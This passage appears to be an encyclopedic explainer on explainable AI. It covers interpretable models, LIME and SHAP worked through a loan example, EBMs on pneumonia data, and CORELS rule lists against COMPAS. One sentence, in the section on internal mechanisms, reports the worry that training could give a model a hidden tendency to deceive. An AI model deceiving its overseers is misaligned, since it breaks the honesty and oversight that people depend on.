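# Where AI explanations should come from: model design, user interfaces or internal mechanisms

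## Three places an explanation can come from

An explanation of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is an account given to a person of why the model produced an output or how it behaves in general. People ask for explanations because nobody writes the rules a modern model uses to score a loan application or continue a sentence. Developers choose a training procedure, which adjusts a large set of numbers until the model's outputs fit a body of examples. The developers may therefore be no more able than a customer to say why the model gave a particular answer. Research on this problem is called explainable AI (XAI) or interpretability. Researchers disagree about whether explanations should come from the model's design, the user interface, or the computation inside a trained network.

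Take a refused loan. A bank's model puts an applicant's risk of default at 50 per cent, and the bank refuses anyone above 40.

The bank could have built an intrinsically interpretable model, meaning one whose computation, or a stated part of it, a person can read directly. Such a model might add points for each missed payment and for heavy debt, then convert the total into a risk. The scoring rule is itself the explanation. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) describes an entry to a 2018 challenge in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked researchers to produce an explainable model of loan default. The model adds up subscores, each built from a few related items. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) reports that this model classified 73.8 per cent of FICO's test cases correctly and ranked a random defaulter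 as riskier than a random repayer about 81 times in 100, the best result among the models compared.

Suppose the bank keeps a model nobody can interpret and works on the user interface instead. The applicant mostly wants to know what would have to change before the next application, so a good screen might show the loan size that would have been approved. The loan officer worries about whether the model is wrong in this case, so a good screen for the officer might warn that few past files resemble this one.

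Or a researcher could trace how the network processes the application, noting which internal quantities rise, which of them increase the predicted risk, and whether deleting one lowers that risk.

### What goes on inside a network

An input variable is one measured item that goes into a model, such as income. Weights are the numbers adjusted during training. The training procedure feeds the model an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, changes each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes from its weights and one input, so they differ from applicant to applicant while the weights stay the same.

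Nearly all large language models are transformers. Given the words "The bank refused her", a transformer splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads compare the vector at one position with those at earlier positions, turn the comparisons into proportions, and bring over a blend of information in those proportions. That is how the vector for "her" comes to carry something about banks and refusals. A feed-forward block then processes each vector on its own. Neither step overwrites the vector; each adds to it:

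new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

After the last layer, the network multiplies the final position's vector by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard function converts the scores into probabilities. The program then picks a token (here perhaps "loan"), appends it to the text and runs the network again.

Attention proportions may not explain a model's prediction, even though they seem to show which words it used. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) recounts two findings that raised this doubt. Jain and Wallace found very different attention patterns that led to the same predictions, and Serrano and Smith found that removing the most attended words often changed little. Researchers turned to interventions, in which they change or delete an internal quantity to see whether the output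 changes as the explanation predicts. For example, if a certain head carries "refused" to the last position, setting that head's output to zero should lower the score for "loan". However, zero may be a value that never occurs when the network runs normally, so some researchers substitute the head's average output. The test can also miss heads that matter, because when two heads do the same job, deleting either one changes almost nothing.

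### True, convincing and useful

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing it is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers kept conflating the two.

In the loan example, suppose the bank's network has learned to rely on postcode, and a separate text generator, trained on loan officers' past explanations, attributes the refusal to the applicant's debt being too high for her income. Both she and the loan officer find this plausible. But halving the debt in the input leaves the estimated risk at 50 per cent, while changing the postcode lowers it to 20 per cent. The explanation is therefore false, and she may spend a year paying off debt only for the bank to refuse her again.

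An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for its output. It highlights random content words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlights than without them, because highlighted punctuation looks silly and alerts them to errors. Yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its output. So neither users' performance nor their approval can measure faithfulness.

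Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation simpler than its model can be faithful for every input, and ask that faithfulness be judged by degree rather than as pass or fail. Six years later, how to measure that degree is still unsettled. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a range of indirect tests that rest on different assumptions and whose conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

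### LIME and SHAP

Much of the debate concerns post hoc explanations, which a separate procedure produces after training. The best-known procedures assign each input variable a share of the model's output. Two of them, LIME and SHAP, can run on the same small example.

In this example, which uses invented figures, the bank's model has three input variables: missed payments, debt, and time in the current job. To "remove" one of the applicant's values, a program replaces it with values from other applicants and averages the model's outputs. Each of the three values can be kept or removed, which gives eight combinations.

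| Applicant's own values kept | Risk of default (%) |
|---|---|
| none | 20 |
| missed payments | 30 |
| debt | 26 |
| job | 22 |
| missed payments, debt | 48 |
| missed payments, job | 32 |
| debt, job | 28 |
| all three | 50 |

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. The procedure makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, counting copies close to the original more heavily. Formally, it looks for the formula g that minimises

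Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f is the model, z an altered copy, π(z) its closeness to the original, and Ω(g) a penalty for complexity. In the loan example, let closeness count so steeply that only the full application and the three copies with one value removed matter. The fit then gives missed payments 22 points, debt 18 and job 2, on top of a constant of 8. These are the drops in risk from removing each value alone. Far from this applicant the formula fails: with everything removed it predicts 8 per cent, and the model gives 20. If all eight rows count equally, the shares become 16, 12 and 2 with a constant of 17, and now the formula misses the applicant's own risk, giving 47. The explanation thus depends on a setting that somebody has to choose. With hundreds of variables the program cannot try every combination and must sample at random, which adds an uncertainty that *Why Should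 You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines.

Still, LIME can catch real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a text classifier that told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. The words LIME highlighted included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with either subject. The high accuracy had hidden the classifier's reliance on them. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group.

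Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Start from the average risk of 20 per cent and restore the applicant's values one at a time, recording how much each adds. The order matters, because missed payments add 10 points if debt is still out and 22 if debt is already in. SHAP averages over all orders. Debt precedes missed payments in three of the six, so missed payments get (10 + 22)/2 = 16 points. Debt gets (6 + 18)/2 = 12, and the job 2. In general, with n variables, variable i receives

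φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other variables and v(S) is the output when only S is kept. The shares add up exactly: 20 + 16 + 12 + 2 = 50. Lundberg and Lee showed that no other additive division satisfies this requirement together with two further ones: an absent variable gets nothing, and a variable's share never falls when its contribution to the model rises.

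The replacement step can create a person who cannot exist. For example, the program might keep this applicant's six missed payments but take the debt figure from somebody who has never borrowed. The training data contains no such cases, so nothing constrains the model's output for them. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of retired children and people who finished school before they were born. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with replacement values that are consistent with the values kept, but the usual shortcut treats the variables as independent.

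Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested the shortcut on artificial data with 20 variables, in which they had made some records abnormal by altering exactly five variables. Their detector found every abnormal record, but SHAP-style values computed with the shortcut failed to rank the five altered variables highest in a quarter of cases when the data had little noise, and in two-thirds at the highest noise level tested. In a second experiment, they retrained an income-prediction network to hide its dependence on sex. The new network agreed with the old one on 98.5 per cent of the census data, yet the overall value for sex fell to zero.

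Frye and colleagues therefore draw replacements only from realistic combinations. But two models that agree on all realistic data then get identical explanations, even if one of them never uses the variable in question. An auditor looking for disguised discrimination may want this, but the explanation is not faithful to what the model computes. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, also found such explanations too dependent on the data and sometimes misleading.

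### Who argues for what

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that decisions that deeply affect people call for readable models. She reasons that a separate explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. The company Guide Labs applies the design approach to language models with Steerling-8B, which routes its predictions through named concepts.

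In their position paper *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations* (2023; journal version 2025), Swamy, Frej and Käser also call for interpretability by design, but in neural networks. They want explanations to be quick, accurate, actionable, understandable and consistent, and cite studies of over 50 explanation methods that found systematic disagreement between them. A method can also be too slow to use. Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain each prediction of an image network with LIME. InterpretCC, one of Swamy and colleagues' designs, selects a few groups of input variables for each case and passes only those to small specialist networks. A reader can then be sure which variables the prediction used, but can't see what the specialist networks did with them.

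*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) treats design and post hoc explanation as rival schools. The design school holds that only models built for explanation can be explained, while the post hoc school holds that black boxes can be explained too and are more widely applicable. Madsen and colleagues think neither has succeeded. Networks with "interpretable" parts usually keep opaque ones, and most firms lack the expertise to build their own models. Post hoc methods repeatedly look promising and are then debunked. The objection to design is much weaker for a loan scorecard, which has no opaque parts, and Madsen and colleagues themselves accept linear regression as readable.

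They outline three approaches. Developers could train a model so that a given explanation method describes it faithfully. They could also train it on inputs with parts missing, so that deleting a supposedly important word becomes a fair test of whether it matters, which addresses the impossible-applicant problem. Or the model could explain itself, though Madsen and colleagues saw little evidence in 2024 that such explanations were faithful.

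Jennifer Wortman Vaughan of Microsoft Research starts from the people who need the explanation. Vaughan and Wallach, in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, argue that what makes a system intelligible depends on who needs to understand it and why, so no single technique is enough. Vaughan (2021), in *Intelligibility Throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, names developers, users and the people a system affects. In the loan case, the developer asks where the model goes wrong and how to fix it, the officer asks whether to accept this score, and the applicant asks what counted against her and whether she can contest it. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) proposes judging success by people's experience, empowerment and well-being. By that standard, even a perfectly faithful explanation can fail if nobody can act on it.

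The case for studying internal mechanisms begins with a limit of attribution, which identifies influential inputs but doesn't show how the model used them. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Chris Olah's "Circuits" programme treats a network as a composition of features (patterns in its activations that stand for something recognisable) joined by understandable algorithms. Researchers have since extended the search for features to large language models using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations in terms of such features. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives the safety argument in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He worries that training could produce a tendency to deceive that is hard to catch from the outside, and he wants something like an MRI scan for models. Barez and colleagues are more guarded. They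 write that traced mechanisms are often incomplete, and that the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is largely untested.

These positions can be combined. A readable loan model still needs a screen that an applicant can follow, and a developer can design a network to make its internal computation easier to trace. Rudin and Vaughan both co-wrote *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), which prefers readable models where they are feasible but concedes that post hoc methods are often the only tools available for large language models. Practice lags behind the paper's argument. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 conference papers on explainability from 2023 and 2024. Of these, 56 per cent claimed to evaluate faithfulness and 11 per cent included a study with users. Of the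 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed, 70.6 per cent had used attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP, and 23.5 per cent had either not checked faithfulness or assumed it.

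## Predicting pneumonia deaths with a model whose curves can be read

In the mid-1990s, researchers in the Cost-Effective HealthCare project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions, but the researchers decided not to try them on patients, for reasons that Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*.

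Another method in the project produced written rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit might therefore send asthmatic patients home without the care that had lowered their risk.

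The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew how to remove it, for example by retraining without the asthma variable, but they worried about patterns they didn't know of. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received aggressive treatment, which would lead a network to rate them as low-risk too. So the project used logistic regression, which multiplies each input variable by one weight and adds the results. It also gave asthma a negative weight, but a person could see that weight and change it. Logistic regression was less accurate, with an AUC of 0.77 on one of the project's datasets, compared with 0.86 for the neural networks. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as riskier than a random patient who survived.

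### Adding up a patient's score

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues went back to another of the project's datasets with a generalized additive model. This kind of model replaces each weight with a curve, so that risk can stay flat up to age 50 and then climb. With pairs of variables added, the formula is

F(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here f₀ is a baseline, fᵢ(xᵢ) is the height of variable i's curve at this patient's value, and fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) is a score from a heat map for variables i and j together. The pair terms capture cases where one variable changes the effect of another, which two separate curves can't express. For example, the risk of death rises with age among patients without cancer, but among patients with cancer it is highest for the youngest.

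The total F is the logarithm of the odds of death, and p = 1/(1 + e^(−F)) turns it into a probability. Each one-point increase in F multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

The example patient is an 86-year-old with asthma and a fever above 41.5 °C, whose other scores are all zero. The asthma score below is invented, and the other figures come from Caruana and colleagues.

| Term | Score | Running total | Risk of death (%) |
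|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 | 10 |
| Age 86 | +0.35 | −1.85 | 14 |
| Fever above 41.5 °C | +1.00 | −0.85 | 30 |
| Asthma | −0.40 | −1.25 | 22 |

This sum is the model's whole computation for the patient, so the table is a faithful explanation of the 22 per cent.

The table also shows how to edit the model. Deleting the asthma curve returns the patient's predicted risk to 30 per cent. A doctor who thinks asthma is dangerous could instead redraw the curve so that it adds 0.4 points, which gives 39 per cent. Deleting a curve doesn't push everybody's predictions up or down, because training shifts every curve so that its average over the training patients is zero.

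### How the program draws the curves

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to the additive models that Hastie and Tibshirani proposed in 1986. Lou and colleagues added terms for pairs of features in 2013, and in 2019 Nori and colleagues presented the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which learns single-feature and pairwise terms efficiently.

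An EBM starts with flat curves, so it predicts the same 10 per cent risk for every patient. For each patient, the program computes a residual, which is the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival) minus the predicted probability. It then fits a very small decision tree to the residuals using a single variable, such as age. Suppose the tree splits the patients at 70, and 14 per cent of the older group died, compared with 6 per cent of the younger. The predictions are 4 percentage points too low for the older group and 4 points too high for the younger. The program slightly raises the age curve for patients above 70 and slightly lowers it for those below, correcting only a small part of the error.

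The program then recomputes the residuals and fits a tree to them using asthma. If 5 per cent of the asthmatic patients died and the model still predicts about 10 per cent, the asthma score moves down slightly. After the last variable, the program starts again with age and repeats the cycle many times. Each tree uses only one variable, so all the age trees add up to a single stepped curve for age. Because each update is small, the age curve doesn't absorb all of the effect that age shares with variables later in the cycle.

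After fitting the single-variable curves, the program looks for pairs of variables that account for the residuals, ranks them and keeps the best few, using held-out data to determine how many. In the pneumonia model, 46 variables made 1,035 possible pairs, and the model included 10 of them. Caruana and colleagues repeated the fitting on 100 random resamples of the patients, averaged the results and used the spread between repetitions to calculate error bars for each curve.

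### What the pneumonia curves showed

The dataset covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. As expected, the asthma curve sloped the wrong way, with asthma lowering the predicted risk of death. The curves for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain did the same, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, had received earlier and more aggressive care, and wanted to investigate before editing the curves.

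The heart-rate curve also looked odd because of how hospitals kept records. In the data, 91 per cent of patients had a heart rate of zero and none had a rate between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered every normal rate as zero. The age curve had small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues thought that retirement and a change of insurance might explain the jump at 67, but they couldn't rule out chance.

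They also built a model of who would return to hospital within 30 days, training it on 195,901 patients. The AUC figures for both tasks were:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, single curves | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

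A random forest averages many decision trees, and boosted trees add many small ones in sequence. The table omits the neural networks, but the conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* describes the additive model as matching the accuracy of the best 1990s networks on the pneumonia data. On these two tasks, using a readable model sacrificed almost no accuracy.

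The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, too many to read through, so Caruana and colleagues sorted the terms for one patient at a time. For a patient with a 93 per cent predicted chance of returning, the top terms were counts of earlier hospital stays, including 19 in the past year. This explains a single prediction well, but an error like the asthma one could go unnoticed if its curve rarely ranks near the top for any patient.

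### Against the models of 2025 and 2026

The strongest rivals are now tabular foundation models. These are large networks trained in advance on many tables, and they can predict the missing outcomes in a new table without further training. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a continuing benchmark that compares methods on 51 datasets chosen by hand from 1,053. It rates each method with Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means an expected ten wins for every loss.

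*TabAbax* (November 2026) reports TabArena Elo ratings of 1,957 for the best foundation model, 1,400 for the boosted-tree program CatBoost, 1,254 for the EBM, 1,173 for random forests and 988 for linear models. By the Elo formula, an EBM should beat a random forest on about 61 per cent of datasets, CatBoost on 30 per cent and the best foundation model on fewer than 2 per cent. The EBM rating is for a blend of differently tuned EBMs, and the default version scores about 1,190. So the parity of 2015 no longer holds for tabular data in general.

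However, Elo counts wins and ignores their margins, which can be small. *TabTune* (2025) puts the typical lead of foundation models over boosted trees at 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy. EBMs also do better on some kinds of data than on others. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found EBMs among the leaders at predicting quantities. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ranked six models on small regression datasets. The foundation model TabPFN had an average rank of 1.63, the EBM 2.26 and the boosted-tree program XGBoost 3.30. Jia and colleagues had used TabPFN, an opaque model, to choose which interactions the EBM should include.

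A large medical comparison found almost no difference in accuracy between an EBM and less readable models. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, used a US telephone survey of 442,067 people to predict who had ever had a heart attack. With all 39 variables, each of ten models reached an AUC of about 0.89. But two of the variables, a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest scan, are often consequences of heart trouble that doctors have already found. Removing them lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05. The EBM then scored 0.8430, the foundation model TabICL 0.8440 and CatBoost 0.8439. The EBM processed 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL took 19 minutes. However, logistic regression reached 0.8405, so the task left little room for curves or any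 other method to improve on a simple model.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues also used the EBM to test post hoc methods, since its ranking of variables is known exactly. LIME identified only about six of the ten most important variables. SHAP came closer but needed hundreds of samples.

### Shared credit, lost interactions and edits that leak

Suppose the pneumonia records also listed inhaler use, and the patients who used inhalers were almost exactly those with asthma. Together, the two variables should contribute −0.4. The model predicts equally well with −0.4 on one of them, −0.2 on each, or −0.7 on one and +0.3 on the other. Fitting in small alternating steps tends to divide the contribution between them, so a reader sees two mild effects when the data contain one strong effect.

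An edit can then fail without anyone noticing. A doctor who deletes the asthma curve removes only half of the error, because the other half is in the curve for inhaler use. If the doctor drops the asthma variable and retrains, the new model assigns the whole −0.4 to inhaler use. The real dataset had no inhaler variable, but it did include wheezing and chronic lung disease.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured such a leak. At their screening threshold, the EBM detected 75.4 per cent of women's past heart attacks and 89.0 per cent of men's, a gap that averaged 12.8 percentage points over five runs. Deleting every term that involved sex reduced the gap to 4.3 points, but didn't close it because other variables also differ between women and men. When they also adjusted the baseline separately for each sex, the gap shrank to 1.0 point. Setting a separate threshold for each sex worked just as well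 and doesn't require a readable model, but editing the EBM leaves a visible record of exactly what somebody changed.

The curves also show association, not cause. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a variable can change the curves of the others. In the readmission data, patients with 100 to 200 outpatient visits a year have a lower risk of readmission. Many of them are dialysis patients who already get regular care, so the lower risk doesn't mean that more appointments would protect other patients. Correcting the asthma curve runs into the same problem. The right score would reflect how often asthmatic patients die without intensive care, which the records can't show because hospitals did not withhold that care. The test data can't confirm the correction either. The test patients received the same treatment as the training patients, so correcting the asthma score will probably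 make the measured accuracy slightly worse.

The usual EBM leaves out interactions among three or more variables. If a drug is dangerous only for old patients with failing kidneys, for example, pairwise terms can't fully capture that risk. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose performance on data where such interactions dominate, though they remain competitive on tabular data, especially small datasets. Jia and colleagues' method can find three-way interactions, but a flat heat map can't display them. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that even the surfaces EBMs learn for pairs are often too jagged for practitioners to check against what they know. Koike's alternative restricts each surface to one smooth bump, and on six datasets it came close to the accuracy of models with unrestricted pairs.

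### When data scientists read the curves

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested whether professionals could use these displays. The team included Caruana and other developers of InterpretML, the software package that fits and draws EBMs. The researchers planted faults in census data on who earned more than $50,000 a year. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, as a careless analyst might do to fill in missing values. This caused a spike at age 38 in the model's predictions.

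Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the data and a trained model. Six had the curves of an additive model, and five had SHAP displays for a boosted-tree model of nearly equal accuracy. Questions directed them to six problems, of which they recognised 2.5 on average. Four of the eleven noticed something wrong with the age spike. One participant with the additive model saw the spike and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." One of the eleven noticed that three job categories were duplicates under different names. The participants rated their understanding of the displays at 5.6 out of 7.

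Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. They randomly assigned each person to the additive model or SHAP, and to genuine or scrambled displays. For the scrambled displays, they rearranged the variable names so that the least important variables appeared most important.

People with the additive model answered questions about the displays more accurately than people with SHAP, and with less mental effort. They were also more sceptical of the model when the display was scrambled. These results are evidence for readable models. But across both tools, only 1.9 per cent of participants could accurately say what the score axis of a single-variable plot measured, and 47.6 per cent did not understand it at all. Many mistook the scores for the model's predictions. About two-thirds rated the model as ready to deploy, and scrambling the display did not significantly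 change that rating. People with more machine-learning experience were more cautious.

The survey participants saw fixed images and could not investigate the data, which may have made them look more careless than they are at work. But the eleven people who could explore the data also missed most of the faults. Better tutorials might help people read the axes, but one display is unlikely to suit everybody. *Gamut*, a study using an interactive viewer for additive models, found that data scientists examine models for different reasons and adapt their explanations to the audience.

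Anyone who adds up a readable model's scores gets its actual computation, but they can still misunderstand what its curves mean. Someone who knows only the asthma curve would conclude that asthma protects people from pneumonia. To see the error, they would have to know that hospitals sent these patients to intensive care, which none of the 46 variables recorded.

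## Predicting reoffending with short rules

A model with 46 curves takes time to read. Some other readable models would fit on an index card, including several that researchers built to predict crime.

US courts use a risk score called COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) in bail and parole decisions. The company Northpointe, now Equivant, sells it and keeps the formula secret. Staff enter a defendant's answers to more than 130 questions, some about things the defendant couldn't control, such as whether a parent ever went to prison, and COMPAS produces a score from 1 to 10. It is the main example in Rudin's case against explaining black boxes.

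### Rudin's case against explaining the score

Rudin argues that no simpler explanation can match a black box everywhere. Suppose a simple model agrees with COMPAS about 90 per cent of defendants. For the other 10 per cent, it gives reasons for a score that COMPAS did not produce, and a judge can't tell which defendants those are. Even perfect agreement would not be enough, since a model can reproduce the scores using different variables. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, say more cautiously that either the explanation is unfaithful or nobody knows how faithful it is. The argument works against explanations that stand in for the whole model, but it doesn't rule out true but partial statements, such as Rudin's own statement that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge.

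Rudin then argues that wrong explanations do harm when the stakes are high. Judges are supposed to weigh the seriousness of the charge themselves, so a judge who wrongly believes that the score already includes it may release somebody dangerous. Mistakes in the data can also stay hidden. With a 1 per cent chance of a typing error in each of 130 answers, about 73 per cent of questionnaires would contain at least one. A defendant who doesn't know how the answers count can't show that an error mattered. Rudin supports this with individual cases, not measurements of how often explanations mislead judges.

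Rudin argues that black boxes usually don't make far fewer mistakes than readable models. For tables of meaningful variables, such as age and number of past offences, she says a readable model of similar accuracy often exists. This matters because a court might still accept poor explanations from a black box that made far fewer mistakes. Her claim about accuracy is the easiest part of her argument to test.

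### Three rules against 130 questions

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a team that included Rudin, tested it with a program called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists). They used records that the news organisation ProPublica had published on 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, all of whom had COMPAS scores from 2013 or 2014. Within two years, 46 per cent of them faced a new charge. The researchers ran CORELS ten times, holding back a different tenth of the records for testing each time. Seven runs produced these rules, sometimes in another order:

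1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

The other three runs added a rule for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. Rudin prints a slightly different version, with an age range of 21 to 23 in the second rule.

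A 22-year-old woman with two prior offences doesn't match the first rule but matches the second, so the list predicts a new charge without checking the later rules or doing any other computation. If she were 23, she would match none of the first three rules, and the list would predict no new charge.

On the held-back records, the lists were right 66.5 per cent of the time and COMPAS 66.0 per cent, counting a COMPAS score of 5 or more as a prediction of a new charge. The difference is not meaningful, because results varied by nearly two percentage points between runs. Neither method is very accurate, since predicting that nobody would face a new charge would have been right 54 per cent of the time.

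COMPAS is an odd test of whether complexity improves prediction, because it may not be complex. Rudin concludes from its documentation that experts designed it by hand and that people could read it if the company published it. The comparison does show that a secret questionnaire predicted no better than age, sex and criminal record. The random forest that Angelino and colleagues trained on the same records is a better test of complexity. It had no significant advantage either, nor did any of the other seven methods they tried.

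### Proving that no list scores better

Older programs such as CART, from 1984, build decision trees greedily. They choose the best first question, then the best next one, and never go back. A greedy program can miss a good combination of questions, and nobody can tell how much accuracy it has lost. CORELS instead searches for the list d with the lowest value of

R(d) = error(d) + λK

where error(d) is the share of training cases that the list gets wrong, K is the number of rules, and λ is the price of adding one. Angelino and colleagues set λ to 0.005 for the Broward County data, so an extra rule had to correct at least 0.5 per cent of the training cases, or about 31 people.

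CORELS had about 122 conditions to choose from, such as "male and aged 18 to 20". These conditions can form 1.8 million ordered lists of three rules and 211 million lists of four. The program uses a method called branch and bound to avoid checking most of them.

Suppose the best list so far has three rules and an error of 33 per cent, so R is 0.33 + 3 × 0.005 = 0.345. The program then reaches the lists that begin "if male, predict a new charge". In an invented dataset of 1,000 people, 800 are men, 380 of whom faced no new charge. The first rule that matches a person determines the prediction, so no later rule can correct these 380 mistakes. Every list with this beginning therefore has an R of at least 0.38 + 0.005 = 0.385, which is higher than 0.345. The program discards all of them, including 1.7 million four-rule lists, without examining any.

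CORELS has other ways to shorten the search. It skips any rule that decides less than a share λ of the cases, because such a rule can't reduce errors enough to offset the penalty for adding it. When two unfinished lists contain the same conditions in a different order, they cover the same people, so the program keeps only the more accurate one. If two people have identical records but different outcomes, any list must get one of them wrong, which raises the lowest value of R that an unfinished list could reach.

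When no candidates remain, the best list found is optimal. Most of the running time goes into proving this. In a test on New York police stops with λ at 0.01, CORELS took 0.008 seconds to find the best list and 70 seconds to prove that no other list was better.

The guarantee covers only the training data, the chosen λ and lists built from conditions that people supplied. Angelino and colleagues, for example, replaced ProPublica's three age groups with five, most of them for people aged 25 or under. With other age bands, the optimal list could be different.

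### Inferring a hidden model from its scores

ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS in 2016. According to Rudin, its reporters fitted a linear model to the scores, with race as one of the variables, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history.

Rudin objects that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear. Suppose the score falls steeply with age until 30 and then levels off. A linear model would fit that shape poorly, and because Black defendants in the data were younger on average, its race term could make up for part of the error even if COMPAS never used race. The model would then predict the scores fairly well but misdescribe how COMPAS computes them. Rudin can't see the formula either, so she says only that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history, which anyone could check if the formula were published.

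### Why a simple model might exist

One dataset can't show that readable models are often accurate. Rudin's general argument concerns the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose error is close to the lowest achievable:

Rashomon set = { f : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }

Here f̂ is the model with the lowest training error L in some class of models, such as decision trees of a certain size, and θ is a small margin. If the best tree is wrong 33 per cent of the time and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every tree that is wrong at most 34 per cent of the time. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Rudin reasons that if the set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one readable model.

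Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned this intuition into theorems. If 1 per cent of 100,000 models were in the Rashomon set, and chance alone determined which 526 of the 100,000 were simple, the probability that no simple model was in the set would be about 0.99⁵²⁶, or half a per cent. But simple models resemble one another, so they might all be inaccurate. Semenova and colleagues call the random case artificial and also prove a result without it. They assume that every model in the set has a simple model close to it, and that similar models make similar errors. A large enough set must then contain several simple models. This result depends heavily on the first assumption, which already grants that simple models can imitate good complex ones. They admit that most of their conditions are hard to verify, and suggest instead that if several very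 different methods perform equally well on a dataset, a search for a readable model is probably worthwhile.

### From noisy outcomes to simple models

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that chance can make the Rashomon set large. Whether someone reoffends depends partly on events that no court record contains, such as getting a job. They argue in four steps that this noise leads to simple models, and the support differs from step to step.

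Noise makes a model's errors more variable. Suppose a model is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, and somebody reverses a random fifth of the outcomes. Its error rate rises to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26, or 26 per cent. The variance of its errors, e(1 − e) for an error rate e, rises from 0.09 to 0.19. Semenova and colleagues prove that several kinds of noise have this effect.

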